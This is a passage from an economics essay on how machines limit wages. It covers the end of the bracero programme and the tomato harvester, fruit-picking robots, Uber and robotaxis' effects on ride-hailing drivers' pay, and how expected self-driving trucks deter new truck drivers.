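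Enforcement can also raise median pay without anyone getting a raise, if the workers who leave the payroll are mostly low-paid. If firms shrink when they lose immigrant workers, as Clemens and Lewis found, their demand for other crew members also falls. The 2025 pay figures reflect little of this because the Bureau combines three years of surveys to produce them, but later figures will reflect much more.

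Economists do not appear to have isolated the effect of robotic mowers on landscapers' pay in any country. Sweden and Germany would be good places to study it, because households there adopted the mowers well before Americans did. The Swedish company Husqvarna brought one out in 1995. However, both governments also subsidise people who hire help at home. Swedish households can deduct half the labour cost of garden work from their taxes, which doubles the wage at which a robot becomes cheaper than a worker. In the household example, the same subsidy would raise that wage from $10.40 to $20.80. A study could account for the subsidy by comparing gardeners with furniture movers, whose customers receive the same deduction but cannot yet buy a robot to do the work.

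## Harvest workers and the tomato harvester

American farming provides a better test than lawn care, although the machine is older. At the end of 1964, the US government stopped admitting the Mexican seasonal workers who picked much of the country's fruit and vegetables. By then, tomato growers could buy a mechanical harvester, but strawberry and lettuce growers had no comparable machine. If a machine limits how high pay can rise, a sudden shortage of pickers should raise wages very little for crops that a machine can already harvest.

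### The end of the bracero programme

The workers came under a series of agreements between the United States and Mexico known as the bracero programme. San (2020), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, counts over four million workers between 1942 and 1964. After the Second World War nearly all of them worked on farms, typically for six weeks to six months at a time. At the peak in the 1950s, almost half a million came each year.

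President Kennedy believed that the bracero programme held down the pay and employment of American farm workers. In 1962 his administration sharply raised the wage that growers had to pay braceros, and President Johnson's administration ended the programme on 31 December 1964. The number of braceros had already fallen to about 179,000 by that last year. Supporters of ending the programme thought it was obvious that pay would rise. A Berkeley sociologist told Congress that extending it was like "repealing the law of gravity". A few economists predicted instead that growers would buy machines, which would cancel out almost any rise in wages.

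### Why a shortage need not raise pay

Clemens, Lewis and Postel tested these predictions in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (2018). (Clemens and Lewis later ran the survey of firms in the H-2B visa lottery.) In their model, growers choose between a traditional method and one that uses more machinery and less labour per acre.

A hypothetical district has 1,000 acres of tomatoes and 95 workers. Harvesting 100 acres takes ten workers by hand or five with a machine, so growers harvest 900 acres by hand and 100 by machine. Growers will use both methods only if they cost the same, so pay is already at the break-even wage.

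Now 30 workers leave. The other 65 can still bring in the whole crop if growers harvest 300 acres by hand and 700 by machine. Growers don't have to raise pay to do this. If pay did rise, every grower would choose the machine, and 15 of the 65 workers would have no work. Pay starts to rise only when fewer than 50 workers are left, because that is too few to harvest the whole crop even with machines.

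Without a machine to harvest the crop, harvest workers' pay can rise until the crop is no longer worth growing. Growers then plant something else or leave the land empty.

The model also makes numerical predictions that can be tested. In a state where braceros made up 30 per cent of seasonal farm workers, losing them should raise farm wages by about 12 per cent if growers change nothing. The rise should be about 3 per cent if growers can only buy more of the equipment they already use, and zero if they can also switch methods or crops.

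### Wages and jobs after 1964

Nobody had compiled the number of braceros in each state, so the researchers collected the figures from government archives and presidential libraries. The worker counts and wages came from government surveys of farmers. They sorted 46 states by the share of seasonal farm workers who were braceros in 1955. The share was more than a fifth in six states, including California and Texas, smaller in another 17, and zero in the other 23.

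After the ban, wages in the six states that lost the most workers grew at about the same rate as in the 17 states with few braceros, and more slowly than in the 23 states with none. If the ban had raised pay, wages should have grown fastest in those six states. For a state with 30 per cent braceros, the estimate by Clemens and colleagues implies that hourly wages ended up about 2.5 per cent lower than without the ban, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 6 per cent lower to 1 per cent higher. The effect could be zero, but a 3 per cent rise is unlikely.

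The researchers also found no clear effect on the employment of domestic workers, but this result is much less precise. The interval for the same state runs from a fall of about 32 per cent to a rise of about 23 per cent, and a rise of that size would have filled roughly half the places the braceros left. The estimate in numbers of workers is tighter, with an upper limit of about 3,300 extra domestic workers in a typical month. The average high-bracero state lost tens of thousands of braceros at the harvest peak.

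### Crops with a machine and crops without

Tomato harvesting employed more braceros than any other activity. The harvester had been available since the late 1950s and roughly doubled how much each worker could harvest, but few growers used it while they could hire braceros. In California, which grew most of the country's tomatoes, use of the harvester jumped as soon as the programme ended. Ohio also grew tomatoes but had almost never employed braceros, and use did not jump there.

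Clemens and colleagues also compared each state's production of each crop before and after the ban. The last column below shows how production changed in states that had relied heavily on braceros, relative to other states.

| Crop | Machines available in 1964 | Relative output after the ban |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tomatoes | Harvester, but not for delicate fresh-market fruit | Small, brief fall |
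| Cotton | Picker, already used for 78% of upland cotton | Small, brief fall |
| Sugar beets | Harvester in general use; thinning and weeding machines on about 40% of farms | Larger, longer fall |
| Asparagus, fresh strawberries, lettuce, celery, pickling cucumbers | Nothing comparable | Large, lasting fall |
| Citrus | Nothing comparable | Fall began after 1962, before the ban |

So growers bought machines when they could and otherwise grew less. This supports the idea of a price ceiling, but machines were only part of the reason wages stayed flat. Lettuce pickers had no machine to compete with, yet their bargaining power was still limited because growers could stop planting lettuce. Landscaping firms can't switch to a more profitable crop, but they can take on less work, as firms that lost the H-2B lottery did.

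The wage data cover all hired farm work in a state, so a rise for pickers of one crop might not show up in them. An older estimate by the economist Wise suggests that such a rise was possible. Working Immigrants' *Melons, pickles and post-Bracero employer response* (2017) reports that for winter melons, which had no harvesting machine, Wise estimated a 67 per cent rise in wages, a 23 per cent fall in production and a rise of only 6 per cent in prices. Clemens and colleagues point out that Wise simulated the loss of the braceros and did not measure what happened after it.

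Some crops that lacked a harvesting machine soon got one. In Michigan, the area planted with pickling cucumbers fell in 1965 and 1966, then recovered in 1967 as growers adopted a mechanical harvester.

### A shortage also encourages inventors

Growers adopted the tomato harvester quickly because it already existed. San studied whether the shortage also led people to invent new machines. In San's model of labour-saving inventions, a machine and a worker are perfect substitutes, so an inventor can't charge more for the machine than the worker's wage. A labour shortage that pushes up pay therefore makes such inventions more profitable.

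San matched 2,563 US patents for harvesting and mowing technology, from 1948 to 1985, to 16 crops by searching the patents' text. Foreign workers' share of seasonal labour in 1964 ranged from 2 per cent in tobacco to 55 per cent in lettuce. After the programme ended, each additional percentage point in that share was associated with about 3.3 per cent more patents a year for the crop. The effect peaked within three to four years and lasted at least 15. It was strongest for harvesting, which took the most labour, and San found no clear effect for working the soil.

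This is good evidence that a shortage of workers redirects invention, but a patent does not guarantee a working product. Six decades after the ban, robots still do very little strawberry picking. The new machines also did not make up for the growers' loss of cheap labour, and land values fell in the counties that depended most on the crops braceros worked on.

In San's model, inventors respond to higher wages, but Clemens and colleagues found no rise in wages. San's explanation is that the new machines held wages down. Inventors may also have responded to the wages they expected, or pay may have risen for particular crops without affecting the state averages.

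### Other explanations for the flat wages

Wages would also have stayed flat if unauthorised workers had replaced the braceros, because labour would not have become scarce. The economist Robert Kaestner raised this possibility. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2020) replied in *Comment on Kaestner, "Revisiting the Bracero Guest Worker Reforms"* that no wave of unauthorised migration occurred in 1965. Mexican records show that 189,528 braceros left for the United States in 1963 and 188,512 returned that year. Nearly all the braceros of 1964 also returned. Arrests at the border barely rose over the next several years, even though the Border Patrol had slightly more staff.

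This reply is convincing for 1965 and 1966, when California's farm wages rose at almost the same rate as the nation's. It is weaker for later years, because unauthorised workers may well have helped to keep wages flat by the end of the 1960s. An internal report by the immigration service found that arrests of adult male Mexican farm workers rose by 600 per cent between 1965 and 1970. Total arrests grew from 86,597 in 1964 to 875,915 in 1976.

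Data quality is a more serious problem, and Kaestner (2020), in *Revisiting the Bracero Guest Worker Reforms*, called the finding "tentative at best" because of it. The survey asked farmers for the going rate in their area, which is less reliable than payroll records. Clemens and colleagues note that the survey's totals for Mexican workers match independent counts. They also argue that one likely error would work against their conclusion, because if braceros earned less than other workers, the braceros' departure would have raised the average wage even if nobody got a raise.

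In *A Reproducibility Assessment of "Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy"*, Collins, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) reran the analysis. They changed the base year, used a newer statistical method and treated missing employment figures differently. They found no strong reason to reject the original findings, but warned that the wide confidence intervals make it hard to conclude that the effect was precisely zero.

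Votes in Congress suggest that machines did not end the bracero programme by leading growers to stop defending it. In 1963, support fell sharply only among representatives of states that did not rely on braceros.

### When the law pushes pay up

If the law raises pay above the break-even wage, employers have a reason to buy a machine even if its price hasn't changed. A rule of this kind required growers to pay braceros a higher wage from 1962, which made braceros much less attractive to hire.

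The best recent evidence comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that a 10 per cent higher minimum wage goes with about 8 per cent more robot adoption in factories. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Top AI economist who found 'significant and disproportionate impact' on entry-level jobs* that they followed about 240,000 single-plant manufacturing firms and used customs records to see when each began importing robots.

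The 8 per cent is relative to the average adoption rate, so its effect is easy to overestimate. If one firm in 100 would normally adopt robots, a 10 per cent higher minimum wage would raise that to about 1.08 in 100. Most firms must have responded in some other way, or not at all. Researchers have found similar effects of minimum wages on robot use in Turkey, China and Germany.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not measure what happened to the workers. Landscaping firms and restaurants have the same incentive as factories, so the direction of the effect probably carries over to services, but its size may not, because that depends on whether a suitable machine exists and what it costs. A study by Grace Lordan and David Neumark is more relevant to services because it covers all industries. According to Mother Jones' *New Study Suggests Minimum Wage Increases Have Small Effect on Blue-Collar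 Jobs*, they found a small effect: a $1 rise in the minimum wage shifted low-skilled employment away from automatable tasks by 0.43 percentage points.

*Do minimum wage laws affect those who are not covered* reports that pay for farm workers covered by the law rose with the minimum wage, while weekly hours barely changed. The study could not rule out job losses.

In the mowing example, a crew that had earned $20 an hour would have had to accept $17 to compete with the robot. An $18 minimum wage ruled that out, so the crew lost their jobs instead of taking a pay cut. Whether they are worse off depends on the other jobs available. A general minimum wage also covers the warehouse that used to pay $14, so a displaced gardener who gets a job there now earns at least $18, which is more than mowing for $17. But the warehouse may hire fewer people at $18, and a gardener who finds no work loses the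 full $20. Leaving aside unemployment benefits, the crew earns more on average with the minimum wage only if more than 94 per cent of its members find work at $18.

An $18 minimum wage can also help gardeners whose work a robot does badly. If the break-even wage in a steep, awkward garden is $19, the minimum stops displaced workers from offering to work there for less than $18. A minimum wage therefore protects pay best in jobs that machines can't yet do cheaply, and it eliminates more jobs as machines improve.

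### Harvesting robots in 2026

The crops that had no harvesting machine in 1964 are still difficult for robots to pick. Stavros Vougioukas, an engineer at UC Davis, says a $250,000 robot doesn't pay if it picks only as fast as one or two people. Leaves are an even greater obstacle because they hide fruit from the robot's cameras.

The table shows roughly how much the break-even wage for a human picker depends on speed, assuming that a robot lasts five years and picks for 1,000 hours a year. The lower robot price is the 2024 world average in *Global Fruit Picking Harvesting Robots Market Growth 2026-2032* from MarketPublishers, a market-research estimate that may be unreliable.

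| Robot's speed | $250,000 robot | $120,000 robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same as one picker | $50.00 | $24.00 |
| Twice as fast | $25.00 | $12.00 |
| Three times as fast | $16.70 | $8.00 |

Repairs, electricity, supervision and sending someone back for missed fruit would raise all of these figures. The US Department of Agriculture is testing a two-armed apple robot that sorts fruit as it picks. *USDA's next-gen apple robot targets 80 percent picking rate* reports a target that, even if met, would leave a fifth of the apples on the trees.

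The Israeli company DailyRobotics told AgFunderNews (*DailyRobotics enters strawberry harvesting race with robot that can pick 2–3x faster*) that its robot picks about 30 kilograms of strawberries an hour, two to three times faster than a person. It planned a commercial launch in California for April 2026. If the robot keeps up that speed through a whole season at a price near $120,000, it would undercut most human pickers. But the speed is the manufacturer's own figure, and earlier companies have struggled. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that Agrobot, an early developer of strawberry pickers, still had only limited commercial use. FarmWise built a weeding robot that worked, but the company had financial trouble and the produce company Taylor Farms bought it.

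There are also very few robots. MarketPublishers estimates that manufacturers made about 273 fruit-picking robots worldwide in 2024. Even if each did the work of three people, the robots made that year would replace only about 800 pickers.

Other machines help pickers instead of replacing them. Vougioukas describes robots that carry full trays out of the field so pickers don't have to walk or run with them. Each person can then pick more in an hour, which raises the break-even wage.

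ASME's *Strawberry Picking Using AI Vision, Silicone Fingers, and a Fan* describes a prototype that sweeps leaves aside, which Zixuan He and colleagues built after noticing that growers constantly do this with their hands. Strawberry growers may also need varieties that hold their fruit clear of the leaves. Mechanical cotton picking was technically possible in the 1920s, but it became practical for many farms only in the late 1940s, after breeders developed taller plants whose bolls opened more evenly.

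## Drivers, ride-hailing apps and robotaxis

Taxi drivers have faced two new technologies since 2010. Navigation software and apps such as Uber and Lyft let almost anyone with a car carry paying passengers, so taxi drivers suddenly had many more human competitors. Robotaxis don't need a driver. Economists have measured the effects of Uber reasonably well, but the evidence on robotaxis is newer and much weaker.

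### When almost anyone could drive a taxi

Driving a taxi once required a good knowledge of the city's streets and, in many places, one of a limited number of permits. Satellite navigation replaced that knowledge, and ride-hailing apps matched drivers with passengers. Autor and Thompson's theory in *Expertise* predicts that when technology takes over the expert part of a job like this, pay falls and more people do the work.

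Berger, Chen and Frey (2017), in *Drivers of Disruption?*, looked for both effects in the 50 largest US metropolitan areas between 2009 and 2015. Uber reached these cities in different years. They could therefore compare the change in a city after Uber arrived with the change over the same years in cities that didn't have it yet. They estimated

ln(outcome) = city effect + year effect + δ × Uber + other factors

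where Uber is 1 from the year the company arrived and 0 before that. The city effect removes permanent differences between, say, New York and Phoenix. The year effect removes anything that happened everywhere at once, such as a recession. δ is then the change that came with Uber. The figures on work and earnings came from an annual census survey of one American in 100.

| Taxi drivers | Total hours worked | Hourly earnings |
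| --- | --- | --- |
| All | +8% | −7% |
| Employees | +4% | −10% |
| Self-employed | +42% | +10% |

These results seem to fit the theory, but most of them are very imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for hours worked by the self-employed runs from a fall of 11 per cent to a rise of 128 per cent. Only the drop in employees' hourly earnings is statistically significant, and it shrinks to 8 per cent and is no longer significant once each city has its own trend. The journal version, Berger, Chen and Frey's *Drivers of disruption?* (2018), reports that incumbent taxi drivers' earnings fell by about 10 per cent relative to other cities, with no significant effect on how much they worked. Berger, Chen and Frey also found the drop when they compared taxi drivers with bus and truck drivers, whose pay Uber should not have reduced.

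Daniels also used Uber's gradual spread but estimated that its arrival cut taxi-driver employment by 8.7 per cent. So there is fairly good evidence for lower pay, but mixed evidence on the number of traditional taxi jobs.

### What happened to the existing drivers

In *Driving the Gig Economy* (2024), Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues object that these averages don't show what happened to people who drove taxis before Uber. The self-employed group mixes people who already drove cabs with new Uber drivers. Looking only at employees avoids that problem but leaves out most drivers, since in 2010 about 163,000 were self-employed and about 42,000 were employees.

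They used tax records to follow self-employed people who had driven in both 2009 and 2010. The table shows the estimated effect four years after Uber arrived in cities that did not limit the number of taxis.

| Earnings from driving in 2010 | Chance of leaving the industry each year | Annual earnings of those who stayed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under $12,000 | 6.6 percentage points higher | About $600 lower |
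| $12,000 or more | No clear change | About $1,200 lower, or almost 7% |

The same competition therefore pushed some drivers out and cut the pay of others. Drivers who earned little from taxis were more likely to leave, while those who earned more stayed despite the pay cut, probably because they depended on the work.

Most of the low earners who left the taxi industry because of Uber don't seem to have moved to better jobs. Uber's arrival made low earners more likely to leave the industry, and it increased their chance of dropping out of all recorded work by only somewhat less. Some of them may have retired or worked off the books. Drivers who stayed didn't make up the loss with other work, since their total earnings followed much the same pattern as their driving earnings. Abraham and colleagues estimate from expenses on tax returns that incumbent drivers drove about 80 miles more a week.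 The estimate is rough, but if it is right, their hourly pay fell by more than their annual pay.

Uber gave newcomers a job that was easy to start. In cities without limits on taxis, each additional year of Uber's presence raised the rate at which people entered the industry by about 65 per cent of the average rate. Four years after Uber arrived, losing a job raised a person's chance of starting to drive by 79 per cent of the average entry rate, compared with 29 per cent for other kinds of self-employment. Before Uber, laid-off workers were much less likely to turn to taxi driving.

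Robotaxis threaten driving for ride-hailing apps as a fallback. They can therefore affect people who have never driven for a living, because being able to drive for Uber gives a warehouse worker a better alternative to their current job.

### Robotaxi fleets and fares in late 2026

The largest American robotaxi operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that it had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) adds an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would require doubling the fleet in just over two months. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's estimates of over 1,200 cars in San Francisco, over 900 in Los Angeles and over 500 in Phoenix.

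Waymo completed about 1.53 million rides in California in September 2026, 50 per cent more than a year earlier, as Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Its roughly 2,100 cars in the state each gave about 24 rides a day. If a full-time driver completes two rides an hour for 40 hours a week, Waymo did the work of nearly 4,500 such drivers. That doesn't mean 4,500 people lost their jobs, since some passengers would otherwise have driven themselves or stayed at home.

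The research firm YipitData estimates that robotaxis took 15 per cent of ride-hailing spending in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16 per cent in Phoenix (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*). Human drivers therefore still do most of the ride-hailing work in the cities where robotaxis are most common.

Waymo also isn't cheap. Its San Francisco rides cost 12.7 per cent more than Uber's and 27.3 per cent more than Lyft's, according to figures from the fare-comparison company Obi, reported in The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup* around the start of 2026. The gap had previously been 30 to 40 per cent. Lyft averaged $15.47, which implies about $19.70 for Waymo and $17.50 for Uber. Tesla's robotaxis charged only $8.17, but they still had a supervisor in the driver's seat in late 2025, so that price can't have reflected savings from removing the driver.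 Amazon-owned Zoox was offering free robotaxi rides in the city in September 2026, according to TechSpot's *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides* (2026).

Waymo's higher fares suggest that many passengers prefer a car without a driver. *The economics of self-driving taxis* (The Economist, 2025) suggests that they like to sit in silence. This preference lowers the break-even wage, whereas the premium that some customers pay for human service raises it.

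A low promotional fare limits what drivers can charge only if passengers can get the car. Someone who can't get a free Zoox ride still has to pay for another one. While robotaxis are scarce, they mostly take individual trips away from human drivers and don't set the price of every trip, so their first effect should be that drivers spend more time waiting for passengers.

Costs will determine how long this lasts. Nearly 48 per cent of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 were driven without a passenger, and its remote staff helped a car about four times for every 100 rides. According to Quartz, S&P Global projects that a robotaxi ride will eventually cost over 60 per cent less than one with a human driver, but expects robotaxis to provide only about 10 per cent of US ride-hailing trips by 2030. The price projection matters more for drivers' pay, because robotaxi rides at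 that price would keep fares too low for most drivers to work.

### Drivers' pay in cities with robotaxis

Gridwise makes an app that drivers use to track their work and earnings across several platforms. It has the most detailed public data on drivers' pay in cities with robotaxis, and the findings changed considerably between 2025 and 2026.

The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay* reports that rideshare drivers' hourly pay fell in all four cities Gridwise examined over the year to July 2025, while it rose slightly nationwide. The Rideshare Guy's *Gridwise Data Shows AVs Starting to Bite Into Human Rideshare* gives the figures for the last quarter of 2025. Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* shows how the platform's share of the fare changed over two years.

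| Place | Hourly pay, year to July 2025 | Hourly pay, year to late 2025 | Platform's share of fares, mid-2024 to mid-2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco | −6.9% | −1.7% | −46.3% |
| Austin | −5.3% | No fall | −18.4% |
| Los Angeles | −4.7% | −3.7% | −3.3% |
| Phoenix | −3.8% | −0.4% | −12.9% |
| Atlanta | Not included | No fall | −28.7% |
| United States | +1.0% | +1.8% | +6.9% (robotaxi cities excluded) |

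In the last quarter of 2025, drivers in the five robotaxi cities completed 5.3 per cent fewer trips an hour than a year earlier, compared with a fall of 2.6 per cent nationally. The fall in Los Angeles was nearly 10 per cent. Pay per trip rose in most of the cities, which partly made up for the longer waits between trips.

In the second quarter of 2026, the median fare in San Francisco was $16.95, the same as two years earlier. The platform's median share had fallen from 19.0 to 10.2 per cent, or from $3.10 to $1.64 a trip, and drivers earned 16 per cent more per quarter. In the five cities together, average bonuses rose from $0.50 to $1.43 a trip, while other incentive payments fell from $0.41 to $0.18.

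Drivers in Los Angeles had no such recovery. Gridwise found that they had worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived (Tidmarsh, 2026, *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*). The platform's share there had barely changed.

### Who absorbs a price ceiling

A gardener may deal directly with a customer, but a ride-hailing driver works through a platform that takes part of the fare. Write f for the platform's fee. If passengers have no preference between a robotaxi and a driver, the break-even wage is

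w* = (R − K − f)/h

where R is the robotaxi's fare, K is what the driver spends on the car for the trip and h is the driver's time, including the wait for the next passenger. If R falls, the platform can reduce f and leave the driver's pay alone.

The table assumes that a trip takes half an hour and costs the driver $4 for fuel and wear. It leaves out taxes, tolls and tips. The fees of $3.10 and $1.64 are San Francisco's medians from 2024 and 2026.

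| Fare the driver must match | Platform's fee | Driver's pay per hour after car costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $16.95 | $3.10 | $19.70 |
| $16.95 | $1.64 | $22.60 |
| $15.00 | $1.64 | $18.70 |
| $15.00 | None | $22.00 |
| $8.17 | None | $8.30 |

The loss falls more heavily on whichever side has fewer alternatives, the drivers or the platform. Drivers can switch to delivering food, and many have other jobs. A platform without drivers has no rides to sell unless it can get robotaxis of its own. A platform losing passengers to Waymo therefore has reason to keep fares down and pay drivers enough to stay, which means taking less for itself. San Francisco's figures fit this account well. In September 2026, Uber also announced plans to cut 3,300 office jobs, nearly a tenth of its staff (Gunn, 2026, *Uber to lay off 3,300 employees as competition with robotaxis grow*), although the layoffs may have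 other causes.

Customers also gained a little. If prices in general rose by 3 per cent a year, an unchanged fare became about 6 per cent cheaper in real terms.

However, platforms can't protect drivers for long if robotaxis get much cheaper. The median platform fee in San Francisco is now $1.64, so giving up the whole fee would offset a fare drop of only about 10 per cent. A 60 per cent drop, as in S&P's projection, would cut the fare for the $16.95 ride to $6.78. Even if the platform charged nothing, the driver would have $2.78 for half an hour's work after $4 in car costs. Very few people would keep driving for that pay.

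A lower fee may also be good for the platform. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (2026) studied a natural experiment at Lyft, which had guaranteed its drivers a minimum share of fares. More drivers came onto the road, passengers opened the app more often and completed more of the rides they requested, and Lyft did not earn less. If something similar happened in San Francisco, the platforms may not have lost much.

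Cutting the fee by $1.46 leaves the driver about 11 per cent more of each fare, so the rest of the 16 per cent rise in drivers' earnings has to come from tips, other payments or more trips. The 16 per cent is also for earnings per quarter, not per hour, so drivers may have worked longer. People who drove only a few hours a week may also have quit, which would raise the average even if no one earned more.

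High hourly pay may also not last in jobs that anyone can join, because better pay attracts workers until the job is about as attractive as the alternatives. Hall, Horton and Knoepfle's *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate* (2023) found that when Uber raised fares, drivers initially earned more per hour. They then worked longer hours but spent a smaller share of them with a passenger, which eroded the gain. NBER's *Impact of Minimum Pay Rules on Gig Delivery Drivers* found a similar result for a minimum-pay law in Seattle. Base pay per delivery doubled, but tips and the number of available deliveries fell, and monthly earnings didn't rise overall.

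The same process should work in reverse when robotaxis take passengers from drivers. Drivers wait longer and earn less, some quit, and those who remain get more trips again. Hourly pay may therefore recover even though robotaxis have permanently eliminated a lot of driving work. The lower hourly pay of 2025 and San Francisco's better figures in 2026 could be two stages of this process, but quarterly earnings can't confirm it. Data on the number of active drivers and their hours would help much more.

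### Why comparing cities doesn't show the cause

Gridwise says that its comparison of markets can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other influences, and the changes in drivers' pay don't closely match the number of robotaxis in each market. In Austin, hourly pay fell by 5.3 per cent in the year to mid-2025, more than in Phoenix, but the city had only about 100 Waymos by then, too few to be a likely explanation for most of the fall.

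Robotaxi companies also choose which cities to enter. San Francisco and Austin have unusual economies and attract people who want to try new technology, so drivers' pay there might have moved differently from the national average even without robotaxis. In Los Angeles, protests reduced Waymo's ridership in the summer of 2025 and presumably affected human drivers too. Platforms can also change bonuses and fees in one city for reasons unrelated to robotaxis. These explanations are hard to rule out with only five cities.

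Other figures for San Francisco are more encouraging. The Economist reported in September 2025 that employment at the city's taxi and limousine firms grew by 7 per cent in 2024 and total pay by 14 per cent, so pay per person rose by about 6.5 per cent before inflation. It attributes the lack of job losses to a growing market, as people use taxis in place of private cars. But the employment count probably leaves out most Uber and Lyft drivers, who are self-employed and compete most directly with Waymo. Waymo was also much smaller in 2024. A later article in The Economist, quoted by Tanglao (2025), predicts job losses in San Francisco as robotaxis get cheaper.

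No published study appears to have isolated the effect of robotaxis on drivers' pay. Waymo had launched in 13 metropolitan areas by September 2026, so economists could repeat Berger and colleagues' study of Uber with robotaxis. They could also study the pause in Waymo's freeway service, which lasted more than two months in 2026 and ended at the end of July. If robotaxis take trips from human drivers, drivers in Waymo's cities should have had more long trips during the pause, with no such increase elsewhere.

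Theoretical work gives reasons to expect both lost income and a continuing role for drivers. According to UCLA Anderson Review, a working paper by Francisco Castro, Jian Gao and Sébastien Martin suggests that a badly managed mix of drivers and robotaxis on one platform can lower drivers' income and worsen service. Uber combines the two in Austin and Atlanta, where its software can send a passenger's request to either a driver or a Waymo. Maryland Smith Research (2026) reports that Tunay Tunca, Yi Xu and Daehoon Noh found that platforms with human drivers remain attractive to investors and passengers for now. One likely reason is that a robotaxi company pays for its cars even when they sit idle, while Uber's drivers bring their own cars and can choose to work only at busy times.

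### Truck drivers who never start

Workers can respond to a machine before it arrives. In *End of the Road?*, Salman (2025) studied whether people avoided truck driving because they expected self-driving trucks. Hardly any of these trucks were in commercial use during the study period, so they could not have displaced many drivers. But people who saw robotaxis, or heard about them from friends, had reason to think that self-driving trucks would follow.

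Salman first compared California neighbourhoods in the same county. After Waymo arrived in a neighbourhood, the share of driving licences that were for heavy trucks fell by 0.6 to 1 percentage point relative to places without Waymo. That is a very large effect, since the state average was about 2.8 per cent. Waymo may have chosen areas that truck drivers were already leaving, for example because of rising rents. Salman was also concerned about this kind of problem.

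New York State offers a better test because it had no robotaxis. Salman used Facebook friendship data to measure how closely each neighbourhood was connected to the parts of Phoenix and San Francisco where Waymo operated. In neighbourhoods with one standard deviation more of these connections, heavy-truck licences fell the next year by 0.23 percentage points as a share of all licences issued, or 9 per cent of the average. Among young people the fall was 0.41 points. Connections to cities without robotaxis had no clear effect, and neither local delivery drivers nor bus drivers showed a similar decline.

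These checks make the result fairly convincing, but San Francisco's robotaxi trials began in 2021, when the pandemic was changing where people lived and worked. New York neighbourhoods with many ties to San Francisco may have changed in unusual ways then. Salman also found that truck driving's share of employment fell in more exposed areas across the country. Applied to all two million heavy-truck drivers, the estimate implies about 180,000 fewer drivers for each standard deviation of exposure, but that is a large extrapolation from one state's data.

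Drivers who stayed in the more exposed areas worked longer hours and earned more. They were also less likely to take on a mortgage. Salman interprets this to mean that they were saving in case they lost their jobs, and that employers may have had to pay more because the career was risky. The drivers may also have had more freight to carry because there were fewer of them.

A simple formula in the paper explains why young people react most. A worker stays in trucking if

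w/(r + δ) ≥ v/r − c

where w is pay in trucking, v is pay in the best other job, r is the interest rate, δ is the yearly chance of losing the trucking job to a machine and c is the cost of changing occupation. Both sides compare the value today of all future pay. Someone who hasn't started trucking yet has no cost of leaving it, so c is zero.

Suppose trucking pays $50,000 a year, another job pays $40,000 and the interest rate is 5 per cent. Without any risk from machines, trucking is worth $1 million and the other job $800,000, so newcomers choose trucking. If they expect a 2 per cent chance each year of losing the trucking job to a machine, trucking is worth only about $714,000 and they choose the other job. An experienced driver who would lose $100,000 by changing occupation stays, because the other job is then worth only $700,000. To attract newcomers again, trucking would have to pay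 $56,000. This calculation exaggerates the danger, because it assumes that a displaced trucker never earns anything again. But it shows how the expectation of a machine can raise pay before the machine arrives, and the higher pay gives companies more reason to buy the machine.

An occupation can shrink considerably if workers who leave aren't replaced, just as a landscaping firm's crews can. If 10 per cent of an occupation's 100,000 workers retire or leave each year, 10,000 newcomers keep the number steady. If only 5,000 join each year, about 80,000 workers remain after five years. The workers who stay may barely notice, or may even earn more because there are fewer of them. The number of ride-hailing drivers could fall much faster, since many quit within their first year.

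The people who lose are those who would have taken the job, like the young women who would once have become telephone operators. Counts of displaced workers don't include them, and it is hard to know what they do instead. In trucking, the largest group of newcomers is people without a job. Some of those who avoid trucking may well find safer careers, but others miss out on one of the better-paid jobs open to people without a degree.

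### Whether to restrict robotaxis

Drivers' organisations have asked several cities to slow the rollout of robotaxis. The Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union says its members have had lower pay, longer waits and fewer fares since Waymo launched there in June 2025. It wants a fee of 50 cents to $1 on each robotaxi ride to pay for training and grants for displaced drivers, according to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026). In San Diego, councilman Sean Elo-Rivera sponsored a resolution on robotaxis and argued that no company should be free to "quietly replace people with machines just to boost profits", *Waymo Comes to San Diego* (2026) reports. In March 2026, unions in San Francisco demanded that Waymo leave the roads until it dealt with safety concerns. One of them, SEIU 1021, cited a shutdown of Waymo's whole system during storms in December 2025.

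One economic argument for restricting robotaxis is that they send money out of the local economy. Quartz notes that a driver in Phoenix spends much of the fare there, while most of a Waymo fare goes to Alphabet in California. Cheaper rides would offset this by leaving passengers more money to spend locally. But Waymo's rides have cost more than Uber's, so passengers have mainly gained a service they prefer. That makes the argument stronger now than it would be if robotaxis halved fares.

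Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, replies that robotaxis aren't eliminating jobs, because people still have to change tyres and calibrate sensors (Fortune, 2026). *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (Landymore, 2026) reports that some former Lyft drivers now clean and service Waymos. But these jobs can replace only part of the lost driving work. On the earlier assumptions, each Waymo in California does the work of about two full-time drivers, and hiring two full-time support workers per car to make up those hours would remove most of the reason for taking out the driver. Robotaxis can preserve the total number of jobs only if cheaper or better service greatly increases the number of rides, or if the displaced drivers find work elsewhere.

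Supporters of robotaxis also argue that restrictions harm passengers and other road users. Waymo's reported collisions in California fell to 6.0 per million miles in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest of the seven quarters with comparable figures. This count includes even minor contact, so it can't be compared directly with police records of human crashes. But if robotaxis do cause fewer injuries than human drivers, keeping them off the road to protect jobs would leave more people injured.

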